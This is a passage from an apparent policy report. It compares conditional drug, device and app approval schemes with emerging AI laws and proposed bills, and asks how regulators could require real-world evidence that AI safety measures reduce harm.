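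The FDA has rarely penalized companies for delaying required studies. A 2007 law let it fine companies that violated post-marketing requirements, but it issued no fines in the first ten years, according to RAPS's *FDA disputes article*, although it did send warnings. Its other sanction, withdrawal, was so cumbersome that the agency mostly tried to persuade companies to withdraw voluntarily, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*. This often worked, and companies have given up many uses of cancer drugs after failed trials, but a company with a profitable drug and a good lawyer could resist for years. The FDA has also ended approvals because a company never finished its study, including one for the fertility drug Luveris in 2016.

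Some deadlines have been lenient. In November 2023, BioWorld reported that the FDA expected final confirmatory results for Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, in 2030, more than two decades after approving it.

### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power at each of these points. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. It can also specify the trial's protocol, enrolment targets and milestones. If a company does not pursue the trial diligently, for example by failing to meet these requirements, the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

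The term "under way" is vague, so the FDA proposed a definition in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is* (2025) describes its three tests. The trial must have a realistic completion date, it must have started enrolling, and the company must have made enough progress for the agency to be confident that the trial will finish on time. The FDA would look at how many patients have joined, how fast they are joining and how many hospitals are taking part. It would make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on an outbreak that hasn't happened yet.

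Makena would have passed the simplest version of this test, because its confirmatory trial had started more than a year before the approval. It needed a stricter rule, reserved in the draft for difficult cases, that requires the company to enrol all the trial's patients before the drug goes on sale. Another option is to run the trial in patients who can't get the drug under its approved use, such as people at an earlier stage of the disease. They have more reason to join, though the result may not apply fully to patients already buying the drug.

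The faster procedure did not apply to Makena, because the law exempted withdrawals already in progress. The FDA first used it against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024, about seven months later, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so it had less to gain from delay. Even so, the FDA's head of cancer drugs, Richard Pazdur, called the process "arduous", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

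The FDA also appears to be using its power before approval. Pink Sheet found that 10 of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial at least under way. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The FDA has begun to refuse applications because the confirmatory trial isn't far enough along. In a 2024 case described in Premier Research's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials*, the company was still testing doses and hadn't enrolled anyone in the part of the trial that would confirm the benefit.

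Starting the confirmatory trial early probably speeds up full approval. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it started later. Some of that gap may exist because easier trials start sooner. The averages also leave out drugs that never reached full approval.

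The fall in overdue trials is harder to interpret. The Inspector General counted 35 overdue applications in 2022, and Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements in 2026, with mostly short delays. But one application can carry several requirements, the two reviews used different due dates, and companies removed some of the worst cases by withdrawing drugs. Nobody has yet repeated Deshmukh and colleagues' study for drugs approved since the reform. The trials required for those drugs typically have a deadline of 3.5 years, so many are only now coming due.

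The reform also does not address weak evidence at the time of approval. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar whom Craven interviewed, doubted that it would have changed Makena's approval, because the FDA accepted poor evidence in wanting to help patients with no alternative. A later review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, examined 24 drugs and found problems with three, all of which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Two are now off the market, and the third has a delayed trial.

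### The case for selling early

A drug that arrives in four years can't help someone who will die of the disease within two, and many people with HIV were in that position when the pathway began. Of the 52 approvals in its first decade, 44 became full approvals. Withholding those drugs until the final trials were complete would have led to more deaths.

The FDA's later record is also better than the delayed trials suggest. By June 2022, it had converted 140 of its 282 accelerated approvals to full approval, and 34 had ended in withdrawal. Of the 108 still awaiting a decision, 73 were less than three years old. About four in five of the drugs with a final decision had succeeded. If confirmation takes four years, patients get each of those successful drugs four years earlier, but they are also exposed for several years to the one in five that fails. That seems worthwhile when the disease is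 deadly and the drug is fairly safe.

The four-in-five figure makes the record look better than it is, because it includes drugs that "succeeded" on a second surrogate endpoint. Conditional approval is also a worse trade when the drug is dangerous or very expensive. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) reports that Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, was approved in 2023 and cost $3.2 million per patient, and that several children died after treatment. Patients who take an ineffective drug may also give up a better one, or a place in another trial.

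A drug that fails its confirmatory trial may still help some patients, which is a reason to be cautious about withdrawing it. The lung cancer drug Iressa failed to show a benefit in its confirmatory trials, and its maker took it off the American market. Further trials showed that it helped people whose tumours had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for those patients only. Covis cited Iressa in defending Makena, but the example also supports the FDA's case for withdrawal, because Iressa had already left the market when researchers identified the patients it helped.

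These arguments support selling a promising drug early but don't justify finishing its trial late. Patients can get the drug in the first year whether the trial reports in year four or year eight. If the drug doesn't work, the later date means patients take it for four more years.

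## Conditional payment for treatments and its record

A payer can stop paying for a treatment without banning it, which ought to make its conditions easier to enforce than a drug regulator's. Coverage with evidence development relies on this power, since a company that wants its product covered has to accept that someone will collect the data. But payers have often kept paying without the data, and no one was willing to run some of the studies.

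### How Medicare's condition works

When CMS sets such a condition, Medicare pays for the treatment only for patients in an approved study, and it doesn't normally pay for the research. The law lets Medicare cover treatments used in research that AHRQ supports, and CMS's *Summary of Comments Received* argues that this support can be an endorsement instead of money. Manufacturers, professional societies or hospitals therefore usually have to pay to collect and analyse the data.

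The study can be a randomised trial, a registry that records everyone who gets the treatment, or an analysis of Medicare's billing records, as long as it can answer the question CMS has set. CMS also expects sponsors to register the study publicly, enrol the kinds of patient Medicare serves, and share their data and code. A sponsor using a surrogate endpoint should cite published studies that followed patients over time and linked the surrogate to their health. AI companies' refusal rates would probably not meet this standard as a surrogate for harm.

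The condition stays in force until CMS formally reconsiders it, which anyone can request. One commenter proposed a three-year limit, with up to two more years in some cases, but CMS replied that many studies need longer. Another suggested ending the arrangement if sponsors failed to report as agreed. CMS answered that sponsors who want to keep coverage already have an interest in complying. That interest is a weak safeguard, because a sponsor can keep its coverage for years while the study remains unfinished.

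*Coverage With Evidence Development: Where Are We Now?* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 27 policies that Medicare set between 2005 and 2022. In four cases, CMS dropped the study requirement and kept national coverage, after 4 to 12 years. In two others, it revoked the national policy after 10 and 13 years and left coverage decisions to regional contractors. CMS itself reports three successes. The USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare's Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* lists four, but one of these is a brain scan for Alzheimer's disease that lost its national coverage.

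One of the revoked policies was for home oxygen to treat cluster headaches. Medicare agreed in 2011 to cover it within a study, but nobody proposed one. No supplier stood to gain much, and experts were too certain about the treatment to want a trial. After ten years, CMS concluded that nobody would propose a study.

Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, were made by a few companies with a strong interest in Medicare coverage, and their registry ran for more than 12 years. But the registry was never part of hospitals' ordinary record-keeping, so staff had to do extra work to supply the data. When Medicare stopped requiring hospitals to submit data in 2018, they had good reason to leave the registry. An AI company's software could automatically record who received a safety measure, but someone would still have to link those records to injuries.

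Medicare still uses the method. Kelly (2026), in *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*, reports a June proposal to cover a type of heart valve replacement for patients with severe valve disease but no symptoms, if they join an approved study.

### What the Medicare studies produced

*Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) followed up 116 studies that Medicare had approved for 26 items and services as of July 2023.

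| Status of the study | Studies | With at least one publication |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32 | 21 |
| Under way, no longer recruiting | 26 | 17 |
| Recruiting | 26 | 9 |
| Stopped early | 14 | 4 |
| Status unknown | 16 | 2 |
| Suspended or not yet recruiting | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 116 | 53 |

Some of the unfinished studies were recent, so the final number of completed studies will be higher than 32. The 30 studies that had stopped early or whose status was unknown are more worrying, as are the 11 completed studies without a publication.

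More than half of the studies had produced no papers, and the rest had produced 556. Eight registries accounted for 281 of these, and more than four fifths of all the papers were about the heart. Clinical guidelines cited over a quarter of the papers from trials and over 40% of those from registries. Janda and colleagues couldn't establish how many of the studies would have taken place without Medicare's condition. A count of papers also doesn't show whether anyone answered Medicare's original question.

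It is unclear how many of the studies had a good comparison group. CMS describes most of them as observational, while Janda and colleagues classify 86 of the 116 as clinical trials, which don't always assign patients at random.

### Good devices or an inability to say no

European payers have used similar schemes for medical devices, which often reach the market with less evidence than drugs do. For *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe*, Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021) interviewed European officials and researchers and found 78 recent schemes in seven countries. The final decision was known for 24 schemes, and in 22 of those, payers had confirmed coverage or extended it because the data were poor.

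Federici and colleagues offer two explanations. The payers may have chosen devices that were likely to work, or they may have found it hard to reverse a decision once a device was in use.

We can't settle this from the number alone. Roughly one in five accelerated approvals with a final decision failed. If devices truly failed at that rate, payers who judged every device correctly would still approve at least 22 of 24 about 11% of the time. If the failure rate were slightly lower, 22 approvals would be an ordinary result.

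Other evidence suggests that payers were unable to refuse. The 22 include schemes that payers extended because the data were poor, which doesn't show that the device worked. In France, manufacturers often failed to supply the evidence by the time of the review. Officials in countries with these schemes rated 13 possible difficulties from 0 to 5. Withdrawing a failed device and agreeing in advance on what would follow from each result tied for the highest average, at 3. Almost none of the schemes had such an agreement, so a payer that wanted to refuse would have had to set its standard after seeing the data, while the manufacturer and patients objected.

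No country had formally compared the costs and benefits of a conditional payment scheme with those of accepting or refusing the device outright, so some of the studies may not have been worth running.

### Strict terms and few takers in the Netherlands

The Dutch device schemes were the exception, because everyone involved signed an agreement at the start. The agreement specified how effective the device had to be and how coverage would end if the device fell short or the data were inadequate.

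A Dutch programme for medicines, running since 2019, also requires an agreement in advance. *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The company applies together with an independent research institute, the doctors' association and the patients' organisation. They all sign an agreement on the study and an exit plan. The company negotiates a price with the health ministry and pays for the data collection, while the institute does the analysis. Only patients who take part in the data collection get the medicine. The national healthcare institute checks progress every year and can end the arrangement early.

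These rules address most of the weaknesses of the other European schemes, but few companies have joined. The government expected two medicines a year, but by April 2025 only six had entered or were preparing to enter. The institute invited the makers of four more medicines to apply, without success. One company said collecting Dutch data wasn't worth the time and money because it could wait for the studies the European regulator already required.

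None of the six treatments has completed the regular programme. Two cancer drugs took a special route and gained normal coverage after 22 months, mostly because of international data. Of the other four, one lost its European authorisation, one went out of production, one was still being studied and one was still in negotiations. It is therefore too early to know whether the programme's studies answer the questions they were designed for. The previous programme did badly, with 11 of the 12 hospital drugs that reached the four-year review needing more time.

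An AI company could decline a voluntary scheme for the same reason, particularly if it already had permission to sell its product. AI models could also disappear from the market, as the two medicines did, and this is probably a greater risk for them because they are replaced much faster than medicines.

### The British multiple sclerosis scheme

In 2002, the British government agreed to pay for four multiple sclerosis drugs that NICE had rejected as poor value. The decision followed protests from patients, doctors and the media, according to Straight Statistics' *Desperate Hubris*. Under the deal, the health service would get money back if the drugs worked less well than the manufacturers expected. Doctors would track thousands of patients for ten years, with a review of the price every two years.

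In principle, the government would pay up to £36,000 for each quality-adjusted life year the drugs provided, according to Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme*. If a company promised that its drug would give each patient an extra half a year of healthy life, the drug would be worth £18,000 per patient, ignoring other costs and savings. If the real gain was a quarter of a year, the price should fall to £9,000.

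To estimate the gain, the researchers needed to know how patients would have fared without the drugs. Everyone eligible could have the drugs, so the scheme had no untreated group, and the researchers used records of untreated patients in Ontario from decades earlier. Boggild, Palace and colleagues (2009) published the first results in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme*, seven years after the scheme began. The treated patients had become disabled faster than the untreated Canadians.

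Taken literally, this meant that the drugs were harmful. But the Canadian records left out temporary improvements in disability, so the researchers had to adjust the British records to match. Without that adjustment, the drugs appeared to work better than the companies had promised, which made the comparison too unreliable to set a price.

Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5* points out that, under the price rule, the companies would then have had to pay the health service to use their drugs. The scheme's scientific committee called it "premature at this stage to reach any decision about re-pricing", and the health service went on paying close to full price. The committee had good scientific reasons for caution, but they were largely foreseeable in 2002. A better contract would have tested the comparison group before using it, set a minimum price of zero, and specified what to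 pay if the results were unclear.

Critics put the scheme's cost at about £50 million a year. Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme 'a costly failure'* reports their estimate that a review after two years could have saved about £250 million. That figure assumes an early review would have been right to stop the payments, which is doubtful because the result depended heavily on the analysis. The scheme may also have distorted later decisions, because NICE compared newer drugs with these four, which it had judged to be poor value.

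The scheme's defenders can say it gave patients drugs they would otherwise have been denied, as even Barchester's *MS drug scheme 'is an expensive failure'* acknowledges. They also credit it with an increase in specialist nurses and clinics. Palace and colleagues later replaced the Ontario patients with a group from British Columbia, and their six-year results suggested the drugs did slow disability. If so, the early critics were wrong about the drugs. They were still right about the contract, because it didn't produce a usable answer in time to change the price, and patients would have had the same access under a simple discount.

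*Politics and its intersection with coverage with evidence development* (Bishop and Lexchin, 2013) quotes a Canadian researcher as saying that "The rules of the game need to be set up front", including a public understanding that the money will stop if the product fails. The British scheme had such a rule but didn't use it. A rule also has to lead to a sensible decision when the data are poor.

### England's Cancer Drugs Fund

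England made a different mistake with its Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for drugs with no effective requirement to find out whether they helped. The fund began in 2011 with £200 million a year for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, and by 2014–15 it was spending more than £400 million a year. Aggarwal and colleagues later reviewed 47 of the drug uses it covered and found that only 18 had trials showing that patients lived longer, typically by about three months.

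The government rebuilt the fund in 2016. NICE now admits a drug only if it could plausibly be good value and further data could settle the doubts about it. The company agrees to a price, a plan for collecting data and a review date. NICE then reassesses the drug and decides whether the health service should fund it routinely. The budget is capped, and companies have to cover any overspending.

Most of the drugs that have left the new fund have gained routine funding. This raises the same question as the 22 European devices, though NICE can avoid some refusals by accepting a drug with a modest benefit if the company lowers the price. Much of the evidence comes from trials that were already running, which keeps costs down but limits the questions NICE can ask. Health service records also show how long treated patients live in ordinary practice, but not how long they would have lived on another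 treatment.

### Medicare and the Alzheimer's drugs

Medicare's condition for covering Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid, described at the start, is stricter for drugs approved on a surrogate endpoint. The stricter condition gave companies a clear reason to complete their trials.

CMS set the condition in April 2022 and in February 2023 refused a request to reconsider it. That July, the FDA gave the drug Leqembi full approval, so Medicare no longer required a randomised trial. CMS (2023) announced that Medicare would pay if the patient's doctor took part in a registry that uses a short form. According to CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease (AD)*, doctors submit data when treatment starts and every six months for up to two years. CMS has also approved three other studies.

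A short form makes it easier for doctors to take part, but it limits what anyone can learn from the registry. The registry can record how often patients suffer brain bleeding. But without a good comparison group, it could satisfy the payment rule and still not show whether the drug slows patients' decline, which is Medicare's main question.

Many people objected that the condition would discourage research. *A review of public comments* found this fear among academics and clinicians as well as drug companies. CMS replied that paying for unproven drugs could encourage companies to develop more of them instead of looking for ones that work. Both effects are plausible, and according to the review, it was too early to judge which was larger.

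### Provisional payment for German health apps

Germany's rules for health apps are closer to what an AI safety measure would need, because they cover software and set a short deadline. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe approved apps for conditions such as depression, insomnia and back pain, and public health insurers must pay for them. The federal drugs and devices agency, BfArM, checks each app's safety and data protection and decides within three months whether to list it.

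A company with good evidence can apply for a permanent listing. One without it can apply for a provisional listing, if it has promising early data and a study plan from an independent institution. The company then has 12 months to show that the app improves patients' health or their care, and BfArM can grant up to 12 more. If the company doesn't show this in time, BfArM removes the app. After a year, the company can reapply with new evidence, but it can't have a second provisional listing.

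Most companies have chosen the provisional route. By the end of 2024, BfArM had listed nearly 70 apps, and only about one in five had proved a benefit when it joined the list. Of the provisional apps with a final outcome, roughly two or three became permanent for every one removed. Around ten apps had left the list, some because the company withdrew them.

That is a more convincing record than 22 out of 24, because the system has shown that it can remove products. The main reason is probably that a German app loses its place by default unless its maker proves a benefit, whereas a treatment under Medicare's condition keeps its coverage until CMS decides otherwise. Removing an app is also easier than removing an implant, since patients don't need surgery to stop using it. A safety measure is as easy to switch off as an app, but removing it may leave users without a replacement.

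The German system still pays too much for weak evidence. Companies largely set their own price for the first year, often around €500 for three months' use, and negotiated prices have typically been about half that. A company keeps its first-year income even if its app turns out not to work. Many studies compare the app with a waiting list or ordinary care and rely on users' reports of how they feel. Users know whether they have the app, so some of the apparent benefit may come from their expectations. A law passed in 2024 addresses part of this problem. It requires companies to measure results in ordinary use and ties at least a fifth of the negotiated price to performance.

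The crisis study would take about two years, so even Germany's maximum would leave little spare time. A 12-month limit would push the company towards a survey or a surrogate endpoint. A short deadline is useful only if someone first checks that the right study can be finished in time.

### AI tools that NICE allows for now

NICE has applied a similar idea to AI. In 2023, it said hospitals could use nine AI tools for planning radiotherapy while the companies gathered more evidence. The tools outline organs and tumours on scans, and a clinician checks every outline before treatment. That year, NICE also restricted AI tools that look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays to research, because it had too little evidence of how they would affect patients. The first decision corresponds to approval with research and the second to use only in research, two of the four options in the scheme that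 Claxton and colleagues devised for NICE.

A draft monitoring plan from NICE for a group of AI products sets out what happens after such a recommendation:

1. Within six months of publishing the plan, NICE contacts the companies to confirm that they have agreements in place to produce the evidence.
2. Every year, it checks that they are collecting and analysing the data as planned.
3. In between, the companies should report any new safety concern, any serious risk to the study, and any significant change to the software that could affect it.
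4. A company that expects to finish late has to arrange an extension.
5. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data are late or unlikely to settle the question.

The duty to report software changes improves on most drug schemes, as does the right to withdraw guidance because a study is going badly, without waiting for proof of harm. But the plan lets the company decide which changes are significant, and a company that retrains its model every month has little reason to report each update. A list of changes that always count as significant, like the one Hill and colleagues propose, would reduce disputes over what to report.

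Annual checks are also too infrequent for most AI products. If a study with an 18-month enrolment period stopped recruiting just after one check, it could lose most of a year before the next. A monthly count of participants would reveal the problem sooner and cost the company almost nothing.

NICE has less power here than Medicare or the German insurers, because this kind of recommendation doesn't oblige hospitals to buy the tools, and withdrawing it doesn't stop hospitals from using them. Its plan is a good model for what to monitor, but an AI regulator would need a stronger penalty.

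### Do these conditions ration care?

The Alliance for Aging Research, an American advocacy group, wants Medicare to stop using such conditions. Its president, Sue Peschin, argues in *Medicare Using 'Coverage with Evidence Development' to Ration Patient Access* (2023) that "CMS is not a science agency; it is a payer", and that it uses studies to hold down spending. The FDA has already judged these products safe and effective, yet Medicare refuses to pay for patients who don't qualify for a study, can't reach a participating hospital or don't want to be research subjects. The Alliance's *Façade of Evidence* (2023) adds that the few conditions Medicare has retired lasted eight years on average, and that low enrolment of rural and minority patients has sometimes been a reason to continue them.

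Figures from the USC Schaeffer Center lend some support to the claim about rural patients, who made up 16.3% of discharges at hospitals that took part in Medicare's registries, compared with 25.4% at other hospitals. The condition may not have caused the gap, because large urban hospitals tend to adopt complicated procedures first anyway. A better test would compare the spread of similar treatments with and without a condition. Whatever its cause, the gap is a problem for the research, because one purpose of the studies is to find out how treatments work in the patients whom earlier trials left out.

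CMS replies that critics should compare its condition with no coverage or much narrower coverage, the usual alternatives when the evidence doesn't meet Medicare's legal standard. By that comparison, the condition gives more patients access. CMS also points out that taking part is voluntary and that patients can pay for the treatment themselves. The option to pay doesn't help patients who can't afford the treatment.

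The reply is strongest for treatments that Medicare wasn't covering before. About three quarters of the 27 policies extended coverage to new groups of patients. The reply is weaker for newly approved drugs, which Medicare has usually covered without asking for more evidence, so the Alzheimer's condition probably restricted access at first. It fails when no study exists, as with home oxygen, because patients have a right to coverage they can't use.

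Tunis, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Coverage Of Medical Technologies In A New Era*, argue for fixing the programme rather than abolishing it, because it is a useful tool for Medicare. They propose simpler processes, more flexible designs and better data systems. That seems right, provided Medicare also makes sure a funded study is open before imposing a condition.

The objection would apply to an AI safety measure if a regulator allowed it only inside a study. The crisis-support chatbot flags 1 million people a year, and 800,000 of them wouldn't have agreed to share their hospital records, so they would go without the measure. On the company's estimates, the measure would prevent an average of 440 episodes of self-harm a year if every flagged user had it (0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 400). Excluding the 800,000 would lead to about 350 extra episodes a year in expectation, which approval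 with research would avoid.

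## Finding the legal power to require a study

Medicare and the FDA can require studies because companies want Medicare's money and the FDA's permission. Nobody pays separately for a chatbot's crisis response, so a government that wants the crisis study needs another way to compel the company. By early December 2026, AI laws in Europe and several American states required companies to report incidents and explain how they manage risk. But the main laws on advanced AI did not require a company to show that a safety measure leaves people better off than they would be without it.

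### Where the rules stand

The European Union's AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from general-purpose models. Makers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but The Framework Newsletter (2026) reported in April that EU legislators broadly agreed on postponing high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to monitor their most capable models after release, report serious incidents and update their risk assessments.

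California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both, along with a law in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* pointed out that the order's proposed testing centre would have no funding unless Congress approved it. The administration has since become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could check that a company follows its own rules without finding out whether those rules prevent harm.

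Congress has passed none of the main proposals. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on advanced AI. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Three House members released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day (Targeted News Service). This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

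Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

The table compares the rules on four questions. The FRONTIER row quotes the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). "Not described" means the published summaries of a rule mention no such duty.

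| Rule | Incident monitoring? | Assessment of safety measures? | Comparison showing less harm? | Money for the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes: "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" | Partly: check "continuous compliance" with the Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code, riskiest general-purpose models | Yes: "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents | Yes: "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | No | No |
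| California, SB 53 | Yes: report a "critical safety incident" | Yes: "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks" | No | None for studies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, in terms close to California's | No | None for studies |
| US order of June 2026 and later demand for auditors | Not described | Developers must hire "external safety auditors" | Not described | None for the testing centre without Congress |
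| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on "reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred" | Yes: "the effectiveness of such mitigation" | No | Registration fees, but none for studies |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes: "incident reporting" | Government staff test models "before internal or external deployment" | Not described | Not described |
| MONITOR Act | Not described | Independent organisations evaluate models before approval | Not described | Not described |
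| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours | Evaluators "periodically evaluate a lab and its frontier models" | Not described | Developers may pay evaluators |

### How far the existing words stretch

The word "effectiveness" comes closest to requiring deployment evidence. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both require a large developer to explain how it uses outsiders to assess the effectiveness of its mitigations. A determined official could read that as a request for a comparison. But a company could hire a contractor to run 500 harmful prompts, then publish the refusal rate and say it had complied.

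The FRONTIER Act goes further for the largest developers. They would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test depends on the risk that remains after mitigation, so the organisation can approve the whole system without estimating R₀, the rate of harm without the measure. For example, if a model's benefits are worth 100 and its remaining risk is 10, it passes whether its classifier cut the risk from 20 or did nothing.

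These rules also leave out the harm in the crisis study. The FRONTIER Act covers single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon, an attack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The chatbot's 10,000 hospital cases a year happen one at a time, so they would not count. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws also require a single incident, while a federal draft from June did not. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider and includes serious harm to one person's health.

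As a result, the American rules on advanced AI require almost no evidence about injuries that researchers could count. They require the most evidence about catastrophes, which are too rare to count, because legislators wrote the rules to prevent them. The legal power to require the crisis study will have to come from elsewhere.

Laws on chatbots are a more natural place to put the requirement. California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count is a surrogate endpoint, and it could rise because more users were in danger, because the detector became more sensitive, or because the chatbot started showing the referral to everyone. A related proposal in Congress, the SAFE KIDS Act, would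 require protective design features and parental settings in chatbots, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). A law that requires such features should explicitly allow approved trials with a holdout group.

California could still get more evidence from SB 53 through how it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a response to the dilemma that regulating early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, has them disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. Much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials sort incident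 reports. Ziosi and colleagues also want a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. If the state asked each company which of its claims rest on real use and which on tests, it would at least learn how little deployment evidence there is.

The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator more discretion. A new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the licensed organisations' assessments, and each organisation would have to submit its "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" to get a licence. The official could reject any plan that relied on refusal rates when a comparison in real use was feasible. The organisations would see developers' unredacted records and could recommend corrections. It is less clear whether they could make a developer randomise its users, because access to records doesn't include the right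 to order a new experiment.

Two other parts of the July text would weaken the evidence. The annual audit of large developers checks whether a company followed its own published framework, so a company that never promised a study couldn't fail the audit for not doing one. Companies could also redact published reports to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a company might use this to hide a finding that its classifier prevents nothing. Competitors deciding whether to copy the classifier would not see that finding, though the regulator would get the full report.

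Anthropic's draft has a narrower purpose and would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on roughly the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", a rule that would prevent only crude bribes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson defended its proposals as "sensible policies". For deployment evidence, the two bills differ less than this dispute suggests, because neither would require a comparison.

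### Powers that could replace a payer

A legal power can get a company to accept a study only if what the power controls is worth more to the company than avoiding the study. A company paying for the crisis study alone would lose $11 million, not counting any lawsuits that a bad result might bring. That loss gives a rough way to compare five possible powers.

**Permission to release a product** is the strongest. Suppose each of the chatbot's 50 million users brings in $10 of profit a year, or $500 million altogether. Keeping the whole service off the market for about eight days would cost the company $11 million. If the regulator could hold up only a new model that would raise profits by a tenth, the delay would have to last about 80 days to cost as much.

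In the United States, no law yet gives a regulator the power to require such a study for AI in general. MONITOR would create that power by requiring approval before each release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. SAFE AI would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, a two-year study that started when those measures took effect would report in the middle of 2030.

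An emergency power to stop dangerous models is much less useful for obtaining evidence than an approval system. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary therefore couldn't suspend a model just because nobody knew whether a safety measure worked, while an approval system would block its sale in that situation. The Secretary could still require new tests by hired attackers before lifting an order, and those might fit into 90 days, but an overdue hospital study couldn't justify an order because it isn't an imminent catastrophic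 risk.

A test before release is also weak if the tester has no power over the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, to evaluate models but give it no power to block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's staffing would limit what such a rule could achieve.

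**Licence renewal** suits deployment evidence better, because that evidence can't exist before release. A regulator could let a service operate for two years and renew the permission only if the study was progressing as planned. EU conditional approvals and provisional listings of German health apps already lapse by default. The permission should cover the service rather than the model, because the company may retire the model before the permission expires.

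The FRONTIER Act already includes a yearly renewal, but only of a registration form. Large developers would have to supply names, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay a fee. Congress could add the status of any required study to the form. The penalty for operating without a current registration would be $10,000 a day, or $10.95 million over three years, so the company would have little financial reason to prefer either registering or ignoring the rule.

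**Public procurement** needs the least new law. Ministries, schools and health services can decide what to buy and require a study in the contract. If a government bought the chatbot for 100,000 staff at $200 each a year, and a fifth of that was profit, the company would make $12 million over three years, just enough to make the study worthwhile. Several buyers acting together could do more. The main weakness is that a company can decline the contract, and those with the most worrying products, such as companion apps, may have no public customers. Because most of the people at risk are not the buyer's staff, an official may also struggle to justify paying extra for the study. Public health services have the best reason to pay, because they treat the injuries.

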